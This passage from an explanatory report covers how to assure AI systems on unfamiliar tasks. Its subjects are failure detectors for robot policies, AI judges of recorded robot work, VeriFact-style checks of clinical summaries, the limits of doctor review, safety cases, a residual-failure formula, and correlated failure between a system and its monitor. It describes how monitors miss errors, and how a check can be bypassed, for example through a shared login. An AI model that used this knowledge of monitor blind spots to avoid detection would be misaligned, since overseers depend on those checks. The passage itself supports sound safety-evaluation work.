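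The fallback can also depend on the task. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but not when the arm is holding a beaker over a flame or supporting a patient. Some rules that sound simple need a learned component. A sensor can measure force directly, but a rule to keep away from glassware works only if the vision software recognises the glassware on a bench it has never seen.

### Reading signs of failure inside the robot's model

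Many general-purpose robots use vision-language-action models as their learned policies. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones. Most earlier failure detectors worked for a single task, so Gu and colleagues built one meant to work for any task.

Researchers ran robots on several tasks and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. At every step, they recorded the model's *features*, the numbers in its last layer just before it produces a movement. In a plot of one model's features, those from failed attempts at different tasks fell in the same region. In one attempt, the features moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

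They then trained a small network to turn the features into a failure score. In the simpler of two versions, the network *g* rates the features *e* at each step, the function σ converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1, and the score at step *t* is the running total:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Training pushes the total up in failed attempts and down in successful ones, so nobody has to mark the moment an attempt went wrong. The second version uses a network with memory. Each version adds less than a millisecond per step.

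The total grows even when all goes well, so the threshold for an alarm has to change over time as well:

δₜ = μₜ + hₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful attempts at step *t*, and hₜ is a margin set by conformal prediction. If a new successful attempt is exchangeable with the earlier ones, its score stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − α. With α at 0.1, at most 10% of successful attempts should cause a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures. It is also based on attempts at familiar tasks, so it doesn't cover the new tasks the detector was intended for.

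Gu and colleagues therefore measured performance on new tasks directly. The table shows the AUROC of the simpler version in simulation.

| Robot model and benchmark | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA on LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST on LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0 on LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| Reproduction of π0 on SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.780 |

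The small average drop is encouraging, especially as some other methods did much worse. The AUROC of one method, which measured how far the features lay from those of past successes and failures, fell from 0.884 to 0.528 on SimplerEnv, which is close to guessing. But the new tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks. On LIBERO, for example, they were three tasks chosen at random from the benchmark's ten, and the training tasks came from the same ten. An AUROC of 0.78 also means that a randomly chosen failure scores below a randomly chosen success 22% of the time. And because the AUROC is calculated from the highest score in the whole attempt, it doesn't show whether an alarm would come in time to prevent harm.

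### Later detectors on new tasks and altered scenes

SAFE's training treats every step of a failed attempt as a sign of failure, even though the robot may do everything correctly until the last few seconds. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a detector to find the moment that indicates failure. They train it so that its highest score in a failed attempt exceeds its highest score in a successful one, and so that scores within a failed attempt are higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

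They compared their detector with SAFE by balanced accuracy, using thresholds that allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful attempts.

| Test | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Hide-and-Seek, familiar tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.852 | 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.870 | 0.801 | 0.885 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.788 | 0.641 | 0.856 | 0.713 |
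| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.966 | 0.914 |
| π0.5, real robot in a kitchen | 0.784 | 0.878 | 0.968 | 0.972 |

Hide-and-Seek did better on new tasks in every test, but results on familiar tasks did not predict how much a detector's accuracy would drop on new ones. SAFE was almost perfect on familiar cube tasks and wrong about a fifth of the time on new ones. Hide-and-Seek was about equally accurate on familiar tasks in VLABench and LIBERO, yet it lost 14 points on new tasks in VLABench and almost none in LIBERO. Late alarms are also a problem, since Hide-and-Seek's score with OpenVLA on new tasks falls from 0.834 to 0.663 when lateness is penalised.

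How useful an alarm is also depends on how often the robot fails. On VLABench the robot failed about 60% of the time, so most alarms were right. If a better robot failed at only 5% of requests, and a detector judged 71% of failures and 71% of successes correctly, only about one alarm in nine would be real. Warnings about unfamiliar requests have the same problem. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures.

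New scenes can make a detector less reliable even when the task is familiar. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated SAFE on extra attempts with added clutter or reworded instructions. They then tested it under stronger changes, which on the real robot included new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The retrained detector separated failures from successes better than the original SAFE in all four set-ups. Changing both the scene and the wording during training helped more than changing either alone.

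In a real-robot test, Rajaprakash and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For π0, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, both below the 0.73 that a detector would have scored by calling every attempt a failure. The comparison is a little unfair because the SAFE and SAFECAST scores are averages over nine alarm thresholds, some of which no developer would choose. The evidence on new tasks is also thin, since only two training attempts and eight calibration attempts with π0 involved new objects or tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change.

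These detectors seem best suited to detecting a robot that is struggling. Gu and colleagues' examples are missed grasps, unstable movements, a frozen arm and an object slipping from the gripper. A robot that smoothly fetches the wrong object may produce much the same internal signals as one that is succeeding. Jiang and colleagues found that robots often do this when an instruction names an unusual target. None of the detector tests measured this kind of error separately, so it is unclear how often the detectors would flag it.

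### Judging a robot's finished work

A model that compares a recording with the instruction could in principle detect that the robot moved the wrong object. It doesn't depend on the robot's internal features, so the same model can work for many robots. But the best model in FailBench reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, and special training didn't help with unfamiliar recordings.

Navasardyan and colleagues compared five models trained to detect robot failures with the general models they were built from. All five scored lower than their originals, two of them only slightly. One of those two, Guardian, did well on the two sources closest to its training, but on the other eleven it scored 0.596, while its original scored 0.639.

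A published accuracy figure can hide such weaknesses. RoboFAC reports 80.6% accuracy on a test in which about 80% of attempts were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly as well. On a balanced sample of 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, the RoboFAC model labelled all of the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

Some mistakes come from poor use of the images. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty. Gemma-4-31B judged the attempt a success and wrote that the apple was in the bowl. In another, the grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show them on the table. The model again answered "success". Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's score from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong judgments but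 also made 160 correct ones wrong.

FailBench covers only attempts at the right task, whether or not the robot did it well, so it doesn't show whether a judge would detect a misunderstood request. A judge given the instruction "Put the bottles from this bench into the bin by the door" would probably report success if every bottle was in the bin, even though the operator wanted to keep the solvent.

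### Checking text against the patient's record

For the hospital assistant, the nearest equivalent is software that checks a finished text against the record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) works much like the software Shah and colleagues used on Stanford's summaries. For each statement in the text, it retrieves up to 50 facts from the patient's notes, and a language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, an AI-written summary said that staff had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The notes showed that the intubation was for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

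Chung and colleagues tested it on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and the majority label became the reference. The labelling took a total of 1,618 hours.

| Text | Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the reference | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | Single facts | 88.8% | 88.5% |
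| AI-written | Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Doctor-written | Single facts | 64.9% | 73.3% |
| Doctor-written | Whole sentences | 66.8% | 66.6% |

VeriFact agreed less often on the doctors' summaries, partly because the doctors used information that was missing from the research records. If "not supported" and "not addressed" count as one label, agreement on these summaries rises to about 79%.

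Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but they measure VeriFact by its agreement with the reference and clinicians by their agreement with each other. Two clinicians who each match the reference 94% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with each other about 89% of the time. By this rough calculation, a typical clinician is right about 94% of single facts in AI-written text, which is better than VeriFact. On whole sentences, the two are about equal.

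High agreement also doesn't show that a checker finds errors, because most statements in an AI-written summary are true. VeriFact found support for 27 of the 30 statements in the septic shock summary. A checker that approved every statement would have agreed with VeriFact on 90% of them without finding any errors.

The clinicians often disagreed about what was an error. On facts in AI-written summaries that at least one of them had called unsupported, agreement fell to 34%, close to the 33% that three clinicians would reach if they always split two to one. A hospital therefore has to define an error before it can measure how many its checker misses.

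VeriFact also depends heavily on its search. In one configuration, agreement on single facts was 70.9% when the search returned five facts and 88.8% when it returned 50. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so it would approve an outdated dose copied from an old note. In *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the released data set, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) add that all the records came from one hospital, whose notes may differ from those elsewhere. The records date from 2001 to 2012.

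A more basic limit is that VeriFact can't check everything a user might request at run time. If the doctor asks for anticoagulant doses and a warning about a new antibiotic, VeriFact could check the doses. It could not confirm the interaction, because that is a fact about drugs rather than about the patient. Like Stanford's software, it also can't detect omissions.

One way to catch omissions is *MedFactEval*, in which clinicians list the key facts a particular summary must contain and several language models vote on whether each is there. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that the vote's agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The key facts are in effect a written success criterion. No one has written such a criterion for a request a doctor has just typed, and if a model wrote it, the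 result would depend on how accurately that model interpreted the request.

### The doctor as checker

Unlike any software, the doctor who typed the request knows what it meant, and will immediately notice if the assistant lays out the doses by week instead of by weekday. A missing drug is much harder to find, because the doctor would have to read the record that the assistant was supposed to save them from reading.

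That reading takes time. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes an experiment by Croxford and colleagues in which physicians took about 10 minutes to evaluate each AI-written summary. Few doctors on a busy shift can spend that long checking each answer. A language model took 22 seconds, and its ratings agreed well with the physicians' ratings.

Reviewers also miss many errors. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages and planted errors in four of the drafts. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. If reviewers missed the same share of the hospital assistant's errors, review would reduce a 3% error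 rate only to 2%. The study was small, and doctors might be more careful with real patients, or less careful after months of good drafts.

Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even very experienced people miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists categorize mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the very experienced ones about 46%.

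A hospital can have the assistant link each dose to the entry it came from, so that the doctor could confirm it in seconds. Links don't reveal omissions, so the assistant could also show the full medication list beside its answer and mark the entries it left out.

### Testing the checks on new tasks

A failure detector or judge, like the system it watches, has to work on tasks that nobody tested. Evaluators can test it with the same methods, such as holding back whole kinds of task, but they need failures as well as successes. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 10% of failures, they need about 30 independent failures, and the detector must catch all of them. If a robot fails 1% of the time, that takes about 3,000 attempts. Gu and colleagues left out a task of picking up a cola can because the robot succeeded 98% of the time, which produced too few failures.

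Evaluators can plant errors more quickly than they can collect natural ones, for example by changing a dose in a correct summary or telling a person steering a robot to fumble. But Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a detector may learn to recognise traces of how researchers produced the failures, which is why three-quarters of the failures in FailBench occurred naturally.

A developer can depend less on these uncertain checks by requiring a person to confirm every irreversible step, whatever the task. The hospital can make a fairly complete list of the assistant's irreversible steps because each one, such as sending an order or a message, passes through known software. No such list exists for a robot, because it can spill, break or contaminate things with the same movements it uses to do its job.

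## Combining the evidence into one safety argument

A hospital could have good test scores, a capability envelope and several runtime checks for its assistant and still not know whether to deploy it, because each kind of evidence supports a different claim and depends on an assumption that needs separate evidence.

| | Task sampling | Envelope claim | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | Failures on requests like those sampled are rarer than a stated bound | Tasks within stated limits of difficulty succeed at a stated rate | The check stops a stated share of failures before they do harm |
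| Assumption | Future requests come from the same mix, and graders recognise failures | The scales capture what makes tasks hard, and raters apply them correctly | The check can recognise the system's failures, and people heed it |
| What breaks it | New kinds of request, new users or a new model | A missing scale, a weak spot inside the limits or an underrated request | Failures that fool the system and the check alike, or a route around the check |
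| Main cost | Experts' time for every new kind of task | Rating many items, then testing each model version inside the limits | Delays and needless interruptions |

Testing can take a lot of experts' time even for a system with one job. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Hyperscribe, a program that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on scoring criteria for 823 cases. After that, testing each new version cost about $3,600 in computing. At the same rate of clinicians' time per case, 30 cases for each of the 849 kinds of request in Stanford's logs would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 clinicians working full time for a year.

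Runtime checks need less preparation but can interfere with every request. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for them: safety gain (the danger a check removes), residual hazard (the danger that remains) and availability cost (the useful work it prevents).

### From the top claim to the evidence

Safety engineers combine such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

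For the hospital assistant, the top claim might be that when this hospital's doctors use the current version, fewer than 1% of requests lead to a failure that no check catches, and no order goes out without a doctor's signature. The 1% is an invented target for failures of all kinds. Dangerous errors would need a separate argument with a much stricter target.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
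|---|---|---|
| Only trained doctors use the assistant, and only the current version | Access controls and version records | The provider changes the model without notice |
| No order goes out unsigned | Tests of the ordering software | A shared login that bypasses it |
| The assistant rarely fails on tested kinds of request | A sample of task kinds, with many cases of each | Graders who miss omissions |
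| Few requests are of unseen kinds | Logs from a pilot | Doctors who find new uses |
| Failures on unseen kinds are limited | Tests on withheld kinds, and the capability envelope | New requests that differ more than the withheld ones did |
| Checks catch many of the remaining failures | Tests with planted and natural errors | Checks that share the assistant's mistakes |
| The hospital will notice if any of this changes | Logs, sampled review and incident reports | Too few reviewers |

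*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety outright from claims that hold only under stated constraints. The hospital needs a constrained claim, because evidence about its own doctors and one version of the model can't support anything broader.

Each link also needs a reason. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposed safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because it places evidence directly under a claim without arguing that the evidence supports it. The hospital would make the same mistake if it wrote "3,000 correct answers" under "the assistant rarely fails". That inference assumes that future requests will resemble the 3,000, and a reviewer can challenge the assumption only if the hospital writes it down.

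Their main complaint is that these safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. A developer looks for dangerous behaviour, finds none and concludes that the model is safe to deploy. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not just because test flights don't crash. On this view, the decision to require a signature for every order belongs in the hospital's argument alongside the test results. But the hospital can't document the design decisions made by the model's provider.

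Feakins and colleagues cite a critic of safety cases, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People who set out to argue that a system is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case grows out of the search for hazards, and they call one written to approve a decision already made "paper safety". The hospital could reduce this danger by having someone outside the project challenge each row of the table.

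*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader framework that covers narrow and general-purpose AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated one connects the technical evidence with the people and institutions around the system, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, such as matching the effort to the risk. The hospital's argument must therefore cover the search software and the doctors' workload as well as the model. It should also address whether failures fall mostly on certain patients, such as those whose records are scattered across several hospitals.

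### The residual failure rate

To see whether the supporting claims add up to the top claim, the hospital can calculate how often a failure gets past every check:

residual failure rate = (1 − u) · p · (1 − c) + u · p′ · (1 − c′)

Here *u* is the unseen share, *p* is the failure rate on tested kinds of request, and *c* is the fraction of those failures that the checks catch. *p′* and *c′* are the same quantities for unseen kinds of request.

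Suppose, with invented values, that u = 0.06, p = 0.01, p′ = 0.20, c = 0.8 and c′ = 0.4. Then

0.94 × 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.0019 + 0.0072 ≈ 0.9%

The assistant narrowly meets its 1% target. Out of 10,000 requests, about 91 failures would get through, and 72 of them would come from the 600 requests of unseen kinds. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the calculation at a time.

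| Change | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91% |
| Halve the failure rate on tested kinds (p = 0.005) | 0.81% |
| Halve the failures that checks miss on tested kinds (c = 0.9) | 0.81% |
| Halve the unseen share (u = 0.03) | 0.55% |
| Assume that checks work equally well on unseen kinds (c′ = 0.8) | 0.43% |
| Assume that every unseen request fails unnoticed (p′ = 1, c′ = 0) | 6.2% |

More testing of familiar requests helps very little here. The hospital would gain more by finding and testing new kinds of request, or by improving checks on untested requests. The table also shows that if the hospital optimistically applied its measured c to every request, it would halve its estimate without making anything safer.

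The worst-case row follows an earlier version of this calculation. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, consider software that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. They assume the software always fails outside that scope, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside it. If the target is a failure rate of 0.2% and the software spends 0.05% of its use outside the scope, tests inside the scope have to show a failure rate of about 0.15%.

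Under that rule, the hospital would have to cut its unseen share from 6% to 0.8%, which would probably mean restricting the text box. The rule seems too harsh for an assistant whose new requests are mostly variations on old ones. But the hospital needs evidence to claim a p′ of 20%, and the decision to release the assistant depends almost entirely on how good that evidence is.

Kläs and colleagues also allow for mistakes in the test data. In their example, the software must miss fewer than 149 stop signs in 100,000 images, but if 0.1% of the labels could be wrong, the limit falls to 64. Medical answer keys are probably much less reliable. If graders wrongly passed 1% of the assistant's answers, the true p could be 2% instead of 1%, and the residual failure rate would rise to 1.1%, above the target.

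The uncertainty in the bounds also adds up. If the hospital has 95% confidence in its bound for each of the five terms, it can guarantee only 75% confidence that all five hold. To guarantee 95% overall, it needs 99% confidence in each bound.

### When the system and its check fail together

The low value of c′ in the example reflects *correlated failure*, in which the same cause makes both the system and its check fail. A model whose training data included little about reversing anticoagulants before urgent surgery is more likely to give a wrong answer. A second model trained on similar text is also more likely to accept that answer, because its training data has the same gap.

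The cause can also lie outside the models. Suppose the only record of a patient's warfarin is a scanned letter from another hospital, which the search software can't read. The assistant leaves the drug out, and a checker that uses the same search can't detect the omission.

Correlated failure makes a check look better in tests than it is in use. In the worked example, the checks catch 80% of failures on tested kinds but only about 58% of all failures, because more than half of the failures occur on unseen kinds.

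Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. The design-effect formula for similar test cases applies here too:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

When judges' errors are this correlated, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would provide less than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

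Choosing more accurate judges may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Adding a different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another kind of automated judge. Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement among human graders or their unwritten conventions, rather than mistakes by the judges.

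A second check for the hospital assistant helps less if its misses are correlated with those of the first. Suppose each check catches 40% of failures on unseen kinds. If the two checks miss failures independently, together they catch 64%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 52%, and if they always miss the same failures, they catch only 40%.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that under the industrial standard IEC 61508, engineers of conventional safety equipment must establish sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor, and look for causes that could disable both. They can treat the monitor as the safety-critical part, and the learned component as not safety-related, only after doing both. These requirements would be hard to meet when one language model checks another.

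Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different information. A comparison with the pharmacy's dispensing records might reveal the missing warfarin even if the search software can't read the letter. The signature check should work as well on unseen kinds as on familiar ones, but it can't stop a doctor from acting on wrong information.

### What the hospital can measure before release

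Before release, the hospital can estimate p by sampling tasks and c by running the checks on known failures. It has to estimate u from a pilot or another hospital's logs, and that estimate may be out of date within weeks of release.

The remaining terms are harder to estimate because a kind of request is no longer unseen once someone tests it. Evaluators can estimate p′ and c′ on kinds withheld from the developers of the assistant and its checks, but these include only kinds that someone thought of.

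Kläs and colleagues wouldn't rely on an estimate of how well general software detects out-of-scope input, because developers have representative examples only from inside the scope. They make an exception for simple signals with a known meaning, such as GPS data that shows a car has left Germany. The hospital has a few such signals, such as an attached image or an account that belongs to a new department, but none of them shows that a user is asking for something new in the text of a request.

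After release, reviewers can measure the share of requests of unseen kinds that end in an uncaught failure, without estimating p′ and c′ separately. They review requests of kinds that have just appeared for the first time and count the failures that got past the checks. In the example, the expected share is 0.20 × 0.6, or 12%, so 100 such reviews would find about 12 uncaught failures and put the true share between roughly 6% and 20%. A hundred requests chosen at random would contain about one. The targeted review also includes the effect of correlated failure, because it counts only failures that got through. It still depends on reviewers who recognise failures and on software that detects new kinds of request.

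The hospital can test a new automated checker on real requests before doctors see its output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) calls this "silent mode". The checker judges requests and answers from doctors' use of the assistant.

### Whether hospitals can share evidence

Small hospitals could hardly afford to collect all this evidence alone, but evidence from elsewhere may not apply. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, July 2026), which is about policing, argues that each deployment of general-purpose AI must generate its own evidence under operational conditions. When two police forces use a narrow tool for the same task, one force's results are informative for the other because the task and the standard of success stay the same. But a general model might summarise a witness statement in one force and sort reports about children at risk in another,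 with no agreed standard for either job.

Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use until evaluators have evidence specific to policing. But that evidence has to come from operational conditions, so a pause would make it hard to collect. Supervised trials could provide some of it. Relins and Birks also want an independent central body to develop the evidence and decide when it is sufficient, because the necessary expertise is too scarce for every force to have its own.

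A model uses the same underlying abilities, such as summarising, for many tasks. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, therefore propose monitoring each ability across all the tasks that use it. They imagine a hospital where a model summarises hospital stays, drafts notes from consultations and writes discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three, but too rarely for any one task to look worrying. Pooling the reports shows that the model omits things when the input exceeds a certain length.

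Pooling reports across tasks makes a real increase easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose staff normally report two omissions a month for each task, and this month they report four for each. Chance alone would produce four or more reports for a given task about 14% of the time, but 12 or more across the three tasks, instead of the usual six, only about 2% of the time. Kellogg and colleagues propose extending this pooling across institutions through a "monitoring commons", which would need standard logs but no exchange of patient data or models.

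The two positions conflict less when applied to each term of the formula separately. The unseen share depends on what a hospital's own doctors ask, and the fraction of failures caught depends partly on how carefully they read, so each hospital has to measure these itself. Hospitals can share test cases and failure reports, especially if they use the same model. A kind of request that is new to one hospital may be familiar to another, so sharing could reduce the number of untested kinds. Relins and Birks' objection is also weaker for a list of anticoagulant doses than for a judgment about whether a child is at risk, because two hospitals could agree on what counts as success for the list.

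Pooling can't reveal an error that every hospital overlooks, which is a real danger when they all use the same assistant.

### Updating the argument in use

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Without such a plan, a safety argument covers only the system and users that evaluators saw before release.

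The hospital can use its logs to detect new kinds of request and changes in the unseen share. It can also work out in advance how much change would invalidate its argument. If the other values in the example stay the same, the residual failure rate passes 1% when the unseen share rises from 6% to 6.8%, so even a small rise should prompt a review.

Reviewing samples of the system's output updates the failure rates. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues run their automated check for unsupported claims on summaries from a 10% sample of sessions. For the fixed automations, they add clinicians' corrections to the test sets. They also periodically re-extract some test patients' records, which can reveal changes in how the hospital documents care even when the model hasn't changed.

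Incident reports are poor evidence about failure rates because nobody knows how many failures go unreported. For Hyperscribe, error reports fell from 79% of feedback entries in September to 30% in December, which Shah, Hines and colleagues take as a sign that their repairs worked. The share could also have fallen because clinicians got tired of reporting errors, and there were only 107 entries.

But a single report can reveal a hazard that the argument left out. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The developers traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and changed the speech recognition software. The hospital should add a case like this to its tests and check whether other tasks could fail in the same way. Even if average performance were good, a single order sent without a signature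 would disprove part of the top claim.

### When to reopen it

The hospital should revisit the safety argument after a model update, because the update can change every failure rate and may alter the calibration of the checks. Shah, Hines and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same 823 cases. The median score stayed at about 84% through changes to the instructions and output format, then rose to about 95% in the version with new underlying models. Rerunning an old test set after an update measures only p, so the hospital would need newly withheld kinds to estimate p′ and c′ again.

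Smaller changes can matter as much. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a record assistant used by Duke University's health system. In May 2026, about 32% of Scout's tasks searched the patient's whole history. By July, Duke had replaced that option with a two-year window, and costs fell. If the hospital made the same change, its assistant might no longer find a severe bleed from three years ago, even though the model would be the same.

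The safety argument may also need revisiting when a new group of users arrives. Scout's pilot began with 213 people who had already worked with Duke's innovation team. When Duke opened it to 8,306 accounts on July 9, 2026, the number of new users per day rose from 2.9 to 61. In an earlier trial, a check of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabrication, which gives an upper bound on the fabrication rate of about 1.6% if the claims were independent. That bound applies to the trial's tasks and users, and Yeh and colleagues didn't measure Scout's performance again after the wider release. New users may ask for different things and check the answers less carefully than enthusiasts do, so both the share of tasks that testing didn't cover and the fraction of failures caught could change.

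The hospital can keep part of the assistant running while it reviews the argument. Duke's users had saved 752 tasks for reuse, and a hospital with a similar list could retest the most important ones first. Doctors could then use those tasks. The text box would stay closed to new users, or to everyone after a model update, until reviewers had checked enough new kinds of request.
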